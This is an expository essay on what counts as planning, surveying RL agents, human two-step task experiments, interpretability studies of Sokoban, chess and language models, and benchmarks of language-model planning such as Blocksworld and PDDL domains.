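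Dyna plans in the background, improving its policy for states it may visit later. An agent can instead plan at the moment of choice, working out what to do next from its current state. MuZero, for example, uses a learned world model to explore possible continuations before each move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses "planning" only for this second kind. In this sense, Ana isn't planning if on Saturday she simply follows a policy she worked out on Friday.

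### Planners and habit learners in the two-step task

Psychologists have used these ideas to study how people choose. A habit learner repeats choices that were rewarded before without considering where they lead, whereas a planner uses a world model to predict their outcomes. The two often make the same choice, so Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which a habit learner and a planner should choose differently.

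Seventeen people each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial they first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called L and R. L led to one screen, say a pink one, 70% of the time and to a blue one 30%. R did the reverse. Each screen offered a further choice between two characters, which paid out money with different probabilities. These probabilities drifted slowly throughout, so people had to keep learning, but the 70% and 30% stayed fixed.

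Suppose someone chooses L, gets the less likely blue screen and wins. Assume that all the values were 0.5 and that a win raises a value to 0.6. The habit learner raises the value of L to 0.6 and leaves R at 0.5. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) gives equations for such a learner, and its updates make no use of the probabilities of reaching each screen. The planner instead raises the value of the blue screen and calculates:

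- L: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- R: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The habit learner is now more likely to choose L again, while the planner is more likely to switch to R, because R usually leads to blue.

| Previous trial | Habit learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| usual screen, win | repeat | repeat |
| usual screen, no win | switch | switch |
| unusual screen, win | repeat | switch |
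| unusual screen, no win | switch | repeat |

The participants' choices showed both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. When Daw and colleagues fitted a program that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61% for habit and 39% for planning. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area that researchers had associated with habit learning, reflected both kinds of value.

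The 39% is not a good measure of how well people can plan, because people who rarely planned in the original task may have had no reason to. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out that the task gave people no incentive to plan, and also analyses data from a newer version in which planning earns more reward.

A more serious problem is that a habit learner can produce the planner's pattern if it keeps track of the last color and whether it won. Suppose it treats "I have just won on blue" as its current situation. By trial and error, it can find that choosing R wins more often in this situation. It can also learn to choose L after a win on pink, L after a loss on blue and R after a loss on pink. These four habits match the planner's column exactly, but the learner never works out where a choice leads.

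Announcing that L and R had swapped screens could distinguish a planner from an agent relying on the four habits. The planner could adjust at once, while the other agent would choose badly until new experience corrected its habits. The original experiment couldn't make this comparison because its probabilities never changed. However, the experimenters had told participants in advance that each first choice led mainly to one screen, which gave them part of a world model before they could form habits. This makes planning more plausible, but it doesn't rule out that participants relied on the habits.

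Daw and colleagues also suggested that a planner's evaluations might train a habit learner, which could then follow the planner's recommendations without planning again. The habit learner's choices would then reflect real planning that had taken place earlier.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) asks whether choices that look like habits could come from action sequences. For example, someone might treat "left, then right" as a single action and repeat it after a win, regardless of which screen appeared in between.

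### Sokoban agents that act as if they plan

A model-free agent is trained without a world model, so by Sutton and Barto's definition it seems to have nothing to plan with. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, nevertheless asked whether such an agent could learn to plan. They thought that the usual definitions put too much emphasis on the mechanism, looking ahead, and too little on its effect, foresight. If a network learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, they asked, should a definition exclude it? They proposed judging an agent by three kinds of behaviour:

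1. It copes with new situations from a range too large to memorise.
2. It learns from relatively little data.
3. It performs better when it has more time to think.

Their main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning in general. The agent's network had three layers, ran through them three times before each move, and kept a memory from one move to the next, but nothing in its design copied a planning algorithm.

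After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of unseen ordinary levels. Three networks whose structure, unlike the agent's, imitated planning solved between 56% and 84%. The agent had trained with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% when the researchers gave it seven. Making some agents stand still for up to ten turns before their first move raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but the pause did not help a simpler type of network.

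The third criterion is the most informative, because a fixed table of reactions doesn't give better responses when it has more time. But meeting this criterion isn't enough to establish planning, since a program that sharpens a blurred photograph may also do better with more rounds of processing, even though it doesn't consider any actions.

The size of the gain also depends on how long the agent has trained. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained a similar agent and tested it with and without eight extra thinking steps. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After that it grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because the agent had learned to solve more of the medium levels without the extra thinking steps. A small gain may therefore mean only that the puzzles have become easy for the agent.

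### Looking for the plan inside the network

Bush and colleagues studied the internals of a similar agent. In their account, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Under this definition, the agent doesn't need a separate world model to make these predictions.

They guessed that the network might represent, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. In both cases the answer is up, down, left, right or never. To test this, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the answer from the network's internal activity. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. The smallest had 160 adjustable numbers, so the probes were unlikely to have computed the routes themselves.

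Together, the answers form a map of arrows. A similar map for Ana would have arrows from home to the bank, from the bank to the shop and from the shop to home. This map gives a route without listing the steps in order.

The arrows often spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several routes growing at once. This resembles a combination of forward and backward search in classical planning. In some games, the agent seemed to start on a short, blocked route and then replace it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five turns, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely, although the board had not changed.

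A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They altered the network's activity by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried random patterns of similar strength.

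| Layer altered | Agent's own route: learned patterns | Agent's own route: random patterns | Box's route: learned patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the published examples, the rest of the map changed to fit the new route. The arrows also became readable at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

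This is strong evidence that the agent represents a route and that the route guides its moves. The evidence that it evaluates routes is weaker, because it comes mainly from selected examples in which the agent seems to change its planned route. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in one other game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies a similar test to language models.

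*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism in a Sokoban agent more closely, locating the plan in particular channels of the network's memory and identifying sets of connections that extend it. To extend a route correctly, these connections have to reflect where a box goes when the agent pushes it, which is part of what a world model would predict. The agent may therefore have learned something like a world model, even though its training was "model-free".

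### An objection to Bratman

In *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a talk at a philosophy and psychology conference, David Barack and Daniel Burnston (2026) use reinforcement learning to criticise Bratman. They define planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. As evidence that people plan this way, they cite multi-stage tasks in which people's first choices depend on where those choices are likely to lead.

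They attribute two claims to Bratman and reject both. The first is that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. If planning is simulation, they argue, it is a form of deliberation, so the intention can at best form at the same time as the planning. The second is that forming an intention makes people switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. But a simulation calculates the value of a choice from the steps that would follow it, so people select ends and means together. This applies even to small movements, such as the path of an arm reaching for a drink.

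The second argument has some force. When Ana worked out that the errand was worth 4.75, she had already taken the walk to the bank and the faulty card reader into account. She couldn't have judged whether the book was worth getting without some idea of what getting it would involve. Accounts in which planning starts from a settled goal leave this out.

However, Bratman can accept that people think about means before they decide. His theory also concerns the period after the decision. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote him saying that once he intends to do something, "the matter is settled". Ana decides on Friday evening, perhaps by simulating the trip, and is then in the state of having decided until she acts. Even if simulation is part of deciding, it doesn't follow that this later state is unnecessary.

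In the case of the two equally good bookshops, suppose the simulation gives a trip to either shop a value of 4.75, and Ana picks the one on the left. Her choice doesn't change either value, so if she runs the simulation again on Saturday morning, she will get the same tie and may pick the shop on the right. Barack and Burnston could reply that arranging to meet a friend at the left-hand shop makes that trip more valuable. But it made sense to arrange the meeting only because she could already count on going there.

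A designer could solve this by recording the chosen shop as part of the state and subtracting reward if the agent goes to the other one. The agent would then tend to keep to its choice. But the record would control what the agent did and make it resist reconsideration, which are two of the things an intention does in Bratman's theory. The designer would have built intentions into the agent, so this solution wouldn't show that a reinforcement learning agent can do without them.

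The experiments don't settle the matter. In the two-step task, people had two seconds to respond and acted on each choice immediately, so they didn't need to stay committed to it. They tended to repeat their first choice whether or not it had been rewarded, but each trial asked them to choose again, so this may have been inertia. The four habits described earlier would also make choices depend on where they lead, without any simulation. To test Bratman's claim, an experimenter could have people choose one day and act the next, and make the other option slightly better overnight. A planner that simulated again would switch, while someone with a stable intention would often keep to the original choice unless the improvement was large enough to be worth thinking about.

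## Represented futures inside a network as evidence of planning

When Bush and colleagues changed the route represented inside a Sokoban agent's network, the agent usually took the new route. Researchers who study language models have used this kind of evidence to define planning. In their definition, a system plans if it represents a future outcome and that representation shapes the steps leading to it.

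Suppose Ana leaves her neighbour a note that begins "I've gone to find". The next word has to be "an" if she is going to write "ATM" and "a" if she is going to write "cash machine". In this sense, she plans if a representation of "ATM" leads her to write "an" first.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call the two parts of the definition forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation causes a particular later word. In backward planning, it also causes earlier words that prepare for that word. A network can plan forward without planning backward. Given "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" next for any capital, so the representation of "Austin" didn't influence that word.

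### Reading a representation and changing it

A language model holds a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can record all these numbers but have to work out what the numbers represent.

One way to look for a represented future is to train a probe on the list of numbers *h* that describes the network's activity, as Bush and colleagues did with a Sokoban-playing agent. The simplest probe multiplies *h* by a table of weights *W*, adds constants *b* and converts the result into probabilities, softmax(*Wh* + *b*). If a probe can predict the last word of a couplet from the network's activity at the end of the first line, that activity contains information about the word.

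A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen note that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although this takes no planning. Researchers therefore also intervene on representations, as in the Sokoban study. They may suppress a representation, add a pattern to it (steering) or replace it with activity recorded from another text (patching).

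*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used both probes and patching on three families of openly available models: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. For example, Ma and Rui gave a model a first line ending in "fright" and replaced its activity at one token with activity from the same line ending in "fear". They then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". In all four models below, probes identified the coming rhyme more accurately at the line break than one token later. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical settings it learns in training.

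| Model | New rhyme after patching the first line's last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information that the probes had found at the line break. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line while they wrote the second. Each percentage comes from 100 attempts on only five pairs of lines, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

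### Preparing for later or leaving useful traces

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, gave two possible explanations for why probes can read future words in a network. The network might compute something now because it will be useful later, which they called pre-caching, or what it computes to predict the next token might also happen to help with later tokens, which they called leaving breadcrumbs.

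Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token to improve predictions both at that token and at later ones. Wu and colleagues removed the adjustments that improve later predictions. Networks trained in this "myopic" way can still use the results of earlier computations, but training never rewards them for preparing information for later tokens.

In an artificial task, a network received random numbers and sometimes had to return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine as its number arrives does not help with the current output but saves work later. When the network had to return the sum 30% of the time, ordinary training gave an error of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

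The difference was much smaller for ordinary English. GPT-2, an early language model, had a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. This means GPT-2 relied heavily on earlier text but gained little from preparing for later tokens. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2, because the features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting future tokens.

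Pre-caching is different from planning, however. A network that stores a sine for later use is preparing without representing an outcome. A representation of "ATM" helps the network choose "an" immediately, so even myopic training could produce it. These results are mainly evidence against treating a readable future word as a sign of preparation.

### The rabbit and the habit

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

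To trace what happened, they trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers then intervened in the original model:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line tended to end in "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
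- When they also inserted a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. This worked only at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
- The "rabbit" features also promoted features for making comparisons, which led to the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to wording that suited "habit".

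They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One poem began with the moon casting its light, and its second line was originally "Illuminating the peaceful night". Inserting "green" changed the second line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and inserting "rabbit" changed it to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

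The insertions are stronger evidence than the suppressions. Almost any damage to a network might stop it from writing "rabbit", but it is unlikely to produce a sensible line that leads up to a word the experimenters chose. In one published example, inserting the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

It is less clear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. They suggest their tools may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

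### A test that applies to any text

Nainani and colleagues turned this example into a general test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Let *yₙ* be the token the model is about to write and *yₘ* a later one. The model is planning for *yₘ* if some feature, active at an earlier position, meets two conditions:

1. **Future-token encoding.** If one converts the feature's pattern directly into scores for every token in the vocabulary, *yₘ* is among the *K* highest.
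2. **Precursor influence.** If one subtracts a multiple of that pattern from the network's activity and lets the model write on, *yₙ* changes, at least one token between *yₙ* and *yₘ* changes, and *yₘ* no longer appears.

If a feature meets the first condition but affects *yₘ* only immediately before the model writes it, the model is improvising. The label is "can't say" if *yₘ* was already in the prompt or if the intervention produces nonsense. Read literally, the second condition excludes Ana's note, because no word comes between "an" and "ATM".

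Testing every feature at every position in a 100-token prompt would take about 42 million tests. The researchers therefore began with the 20,000 to 30,000 feature-position pairs that together accounted for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token. They kept the features that encoded a later token, suppressed together all those that encoded the same token, and worked backwards to find the earliest position where the suppression made a difference.

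Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", a good rhyme that it produced by improvising. No features met both conditions. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last step, where cues from the sound and from the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it" seemed to combine.

They also analysed 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, and identified planning in 13, improvisation in 11 and neither in the rest. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature for "1" was active. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

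This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the inserted rabbits, because closing the bracket early would have removed the "1" regardless of its cause. The feature was also active in the network's first layer, at the word "sorted", so it may reflect a simple association between sorting and "1" rather than a step the network has worked out.

The same test suggests that a model can plan badly. The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had to write the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. It had features for the "2" in that formula, but also for a minus sign in a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to write the correct formula.

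### Why the rhyming studies disagree

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion from Nainani and colleagues. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism". To make a model rhyme with "pain" instead of "sick", they recorded its average activity at the end of lines with each rhyme, subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme in all the models, though less reliably in those that rhymed poorly to begin with.

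They usually made this change at the last word of the first line. That is much like changing the word in the input, so a network that uses that word later will rhyme differently even if it hasn't yet selected a rhyme. The line break is a better place to test for a plan. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's results for the models both teams studied.

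Maar and colleagues' better evidence for planning in the other models comes from the words before the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. It produced a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had made that rhyme more likely. For example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The earlier words may change in this way even if the model has not selected a final word, if the sound of the first line's ending makes certain phrases more likely as the second line goes on. Maar and colleagues would still count aiming at a sound as planning, since their definition requires only a representation of some property of the later word.

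Hanna and Ameisen found less backward planning in Qwen-3 models. In the larger ones, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words the models wrote after this change made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

Hanna and Ameisen had clearer results with a task that requires choosing between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", only the model with 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an", which fits "accountant", while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying the activity of these features by five often corrected it. These results might instead mean that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this explanation is less plausible for another task,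 where models choose between "is" and "are" before writing the number, as in "there is 1 dog left".

### Looking ahead in chess

Look-ahead in chess is closer to classical planning than choosing a rhyme is, because a chess move changes the state of a board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero's network without its usual search program. The network holds a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to guess where it might represent a future move.

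In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. For each one, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move, recorded Leela's internal activity on the changed board, and patched it into Leela's processing of the original position, one square at a time.

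In one of the middle layers, patching the third move's target square was equivalent, on average, to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, was equivalent to lowering it only to about 37%. One attention head often carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking that connection was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could identify the third move's target square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

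These results are good evidence that Leela's representation of a future move affects its present choice. They cover only one line of play in each of the difficult puzzles it solved, so they don't show that it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that Leela considers several sequences and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences learned in training can override the look-ahead. A network may therefore represent a good continuation and still play something else.

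### Longer horizons

The rhyming experiments cover about eight tokens, whereas a model's written reasoning can run to thousands. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer while it was still reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the study's 12 kinds of task. When the task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, the probes did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit. The probability of the right answer then rose above 90%. On easier questions, early activity gave a rough indication of the answer.

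Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic horizon", but their evidence comes from probes, which don't show what information the models use. A network could also have a plan without having computed the answer yet, just as a person can plan to count her money at the bank without knowing the total.

The horizon also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on text generated from a grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths also held considerable information about later tokens. Path finding is more like Ana's errand than poetry is, because a wrong early step can make the destination unreachable.

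### Whether the criterion identifies planning

A future word is not a goal state of the world. Ana's goal is to be at home with the book, and writing "home" at the end of a list doesn't get her there. Defenders of the criterion can reply that, for a language model, the text so far is the state and adding a token is an action, so a line ending in "rabbit" can be a goal. This reply works for poems, but a model that lists Ana's five steps might represent the word "home" in advance without representing where she is or what she is carrying. A more relevant experiment would be to change whatever represents her having cash and check whether the trip to the bank disappears from the list.

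The criterion may also be too broad. A thermostat set to 20 degrees represents a temperature that the room doesn't yet have. One can read the setting, and changing it changes when the heating comes on, so the thermostat passes both tests. Someone else chose that setting, though, and the thermostat has only one way of reaching it, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku formed its candidates from the first line, and different candidates led to different sentences. The criterion would have to make these differences requirements to exclude the thermostat. Even then, it wouldn't require a system to compare ways of reaching the outcome, as Bush and colleagues required of their Sokoban agent.

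The test can also exclude too much. In the reinforcement-learning version of the errand, Ana chooses her next action from a table of values, such as 7 for being at the bank with cash. Sutton and Barto classify computing those values as planning, but none of the numbers represents the particular outcome of being at home with the book. A planner that searches backwards represents the goal, but it settles the walk home before the walk to the bank, so a test that looks for effects on the next step could miss a half-finished plan. Nainani and colleagues say their definition isn't meant to be exhaustive. On that view, passing the test is evidence of planning, but a system that fails it may still plan in some other way.

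A failure may also be due to the tools. Nainani and colleagues assume that a plan for a word will appear as features that favour that word. But Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, which a search for whole-word features could miss. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) changed the rhyme in Gemma-2-2B by inserting features, after six other methods had failed.

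That success is hard to interpret. The insertion worked at the last token of the prompt, and in the main published example the prompt already contained all of the final line except its last word, so the experiment changed the next word rather than one the model was preparing for. Jacopin adds in a July 2026 correction that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in the models tested.

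Defenders can point to results that don't depend on a single tool. Ma and Rui found the same pattern with both steering and patching in their three largest models, and the chess study combined probes with two kinds of intervention. But few large open models have suitable features available, so most of the detailed evidence comes from small models, where Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest planning is weakest.

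## Sound methods and solved tasks in the tests of language models

A planner is sound if every plan it could return is valid. Its coverage is the number of test problems for which it finds a valid plan within the limits set. Neither property implies the other. Suppose one program returns valid plans for 90 of 100 errands and faulty plans for the other ten, while another returns valid plans for 60 and nothing for the rest. The first program has higher coverage but isn't sound, while the second may be. Researchers have judged language models by both standards, and the models' coverage has changed greatly since the first tests in 2022.

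### The first tests

In *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on Blocksworld, a standard domain in which the planner rearranges blocks into given stacks, moving one at a time. The prompt explained the actions in English and included a solved example. GPT-3 solved three of 500 problems. In one published failure, it put the red block on the blue one and then tried to pick up the blue one, although the prompt said that a block can be picked up only if nothing is on top of it. The researchers did not claim that language models could never do better.

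A year later, in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on Logistics, which involves delivering packages by truck and plane. A verifier called VAL checked the plans.

| Problems, described in English | Solved without an example | Solved with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 210 of 600 | 206 of 600 |
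| Logistics | 15 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 1 of 600 | 26 of 600 |
| Blocksworld with random names | 0 of 600 | 12 of 600 |

The average was about 12%. In the misleading version, "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", but the preconditions and effects stayed the same. Renaming "withdraw" as z1, "at-bank" as q3 and "has-cash" as q7 would disguise Ana's errand in the same way. Because z1 would still require q3 and add q7, a classical planner would search exactly as before, but anyone who relied on knowing what people do at banks would lose that help.

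The researchers also gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 of them produced a valid plan. GPT-4's performance collapsed on the disguised version, but the researchers didn't test people on it, so it is unclear how much their performance would fall.

GPT-4's mistakes went beyond getting steps in the wrong order. When Valmeekam and colleagues checked its Blocksworld plans while ignoring all preconditions and deletions, about 39% still failed to reach the goal. The heuristics of classical planners also ignore deletions.

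### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran these tests, concluded that language models can't plan. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that they perform "approximate retrieval", rebuilding likely text word by word from patterns in their training data. He compares this to a job applicant who has practised so many interview questions that a right answer is no longer evidence of reasoning. Changing the names makes retrieval harder without changing the problem, so he took the sharp drop in GPT-4's performance as evidence that it had been retrieving plans.

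Kambhampati considered two ways of improving the results. One is to train the model on solved problems. After training on 1,000 of them, GPT-3 solved 122 of 600 new Blocksworld problems, but he holds that even a much larger gain would only show better retrieval. His position is therefore difficult to refute with results on familiar kinds of problem, and it depends heavily on the test with disguised names.

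The other approach is to have the model criticise its own plans. His group had tried this with graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and checking its own work made its results worse because it failed to recognise correct answers.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, that a language model can't be carrying out a search whose length depends on the problem, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the problem is. This is a good argument about a model that answers at once, but it is much weaker for a model that writes more reasoning when a problem is harder, since the total time then depends on the problem.

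They also distinguish knowing about planning from putting together a plan that works. A model can list what a wedding involves, and readers may take the list for a plan because nobody tries to carry it out as written. They therefore propose using the model's knowledge in a loop:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A verifier checks whether it is valid. Other programs may check its style or the user's preferences.
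3. If the plan fails, the language model receives feedback, which can range from "try again" to a list of every fault, and proposes another.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes all the checks for correctness or the attempts run out.

This method is sound because of the verifier, but its completeness depends on the language model eventually proposing a valid plan. Valmeekam and colleagues had tried the loop on problems that GPT-4 had failed, 50 from each domain, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the 50 problems in Blocksworld and 35 in Logistics, but only five in Blocksworld with misleading names.

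### A test with 360 new problems

Later models did far better without feedback. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, updated in 2026) generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each language model received each problem in PDDL, with examples from two other domains, and had one attempt at it without tools. VAL checked the results. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

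Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, solved 245 of the 360 problems. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift and its passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
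| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The lead of 11 problems depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Planners did better in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. When the names were disguised, they led in Floortile but no longer in Transport. Even so, the result is very different from GPT-4's, and the problems were much harder.

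The problems with disguised names are the more important test of Kambhampati's argument. When the names were disguised, GPT-5 solved 152 problems instead of 205 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 93 instead of 157, so these models still relied considerably on what words mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems.

Retrieval looks like a poor explanation for most of the model's results, though the model may have recognised the domains despite the disguise. Its written reasoning often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four. If recognition explained its success, we would expect disguised names to do more damage in the domains it didn't recognise. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This isn't conclusive, because a model can recognise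 a domain without writing its name.

Language models compare less favourably on computing resources. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips, and the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time. The 30-minute limit therefore did not give planners and language models equal resources. It is unknown how many more problems the planners would have solved with as much computing, since the number of states can grow so fast that extra time adds little.

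Newer tests show that coverage still depends heavily on the kind of problem. *MindTopo* (2026) uses puzzles about spatial relations such as enclosure, without PDDL. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on its planning tasks, 49.8%. On the easy level it scored 81.9%, against 99.9% for people. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents built on language models worked from English descriptions of PDDL problems. Of the 40 solvable problems, three went unsolved by every combination of model and method when the agents planned before acting, and ten went unsolved when they planned while acting. Plan length alone did not explain which problems were hard.

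### How close the plans come to the shortest

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether a language model's plans are also short. They designed Blocksworld problems in which certain target blocks, buried in different towers, had to end up in one stack. If *d* blocks lie on top of the *k* targets, the shortest plan has

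2*d* + 2(*k* − 1)

actions. Each covering block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Each target except the lowest takes two more to pick up and stack. One problem had two targets, with seven blocks on one and three on the other, so the shortest plan had 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

They tested Gemini 3 Pro on this kind of problem and on a variant with two targets in each tower, which needs a slightly different formula.

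| What makes the problems harder | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| taller towers, with one target | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| more towers, with one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| more towers, with two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |
| towers, height and targets all increasing | 33 | 16 | 16 |

Bohnet and colleagues also mention a success rate of about 58% for the two middle sets, which doesn't match these counts from their detailed results.

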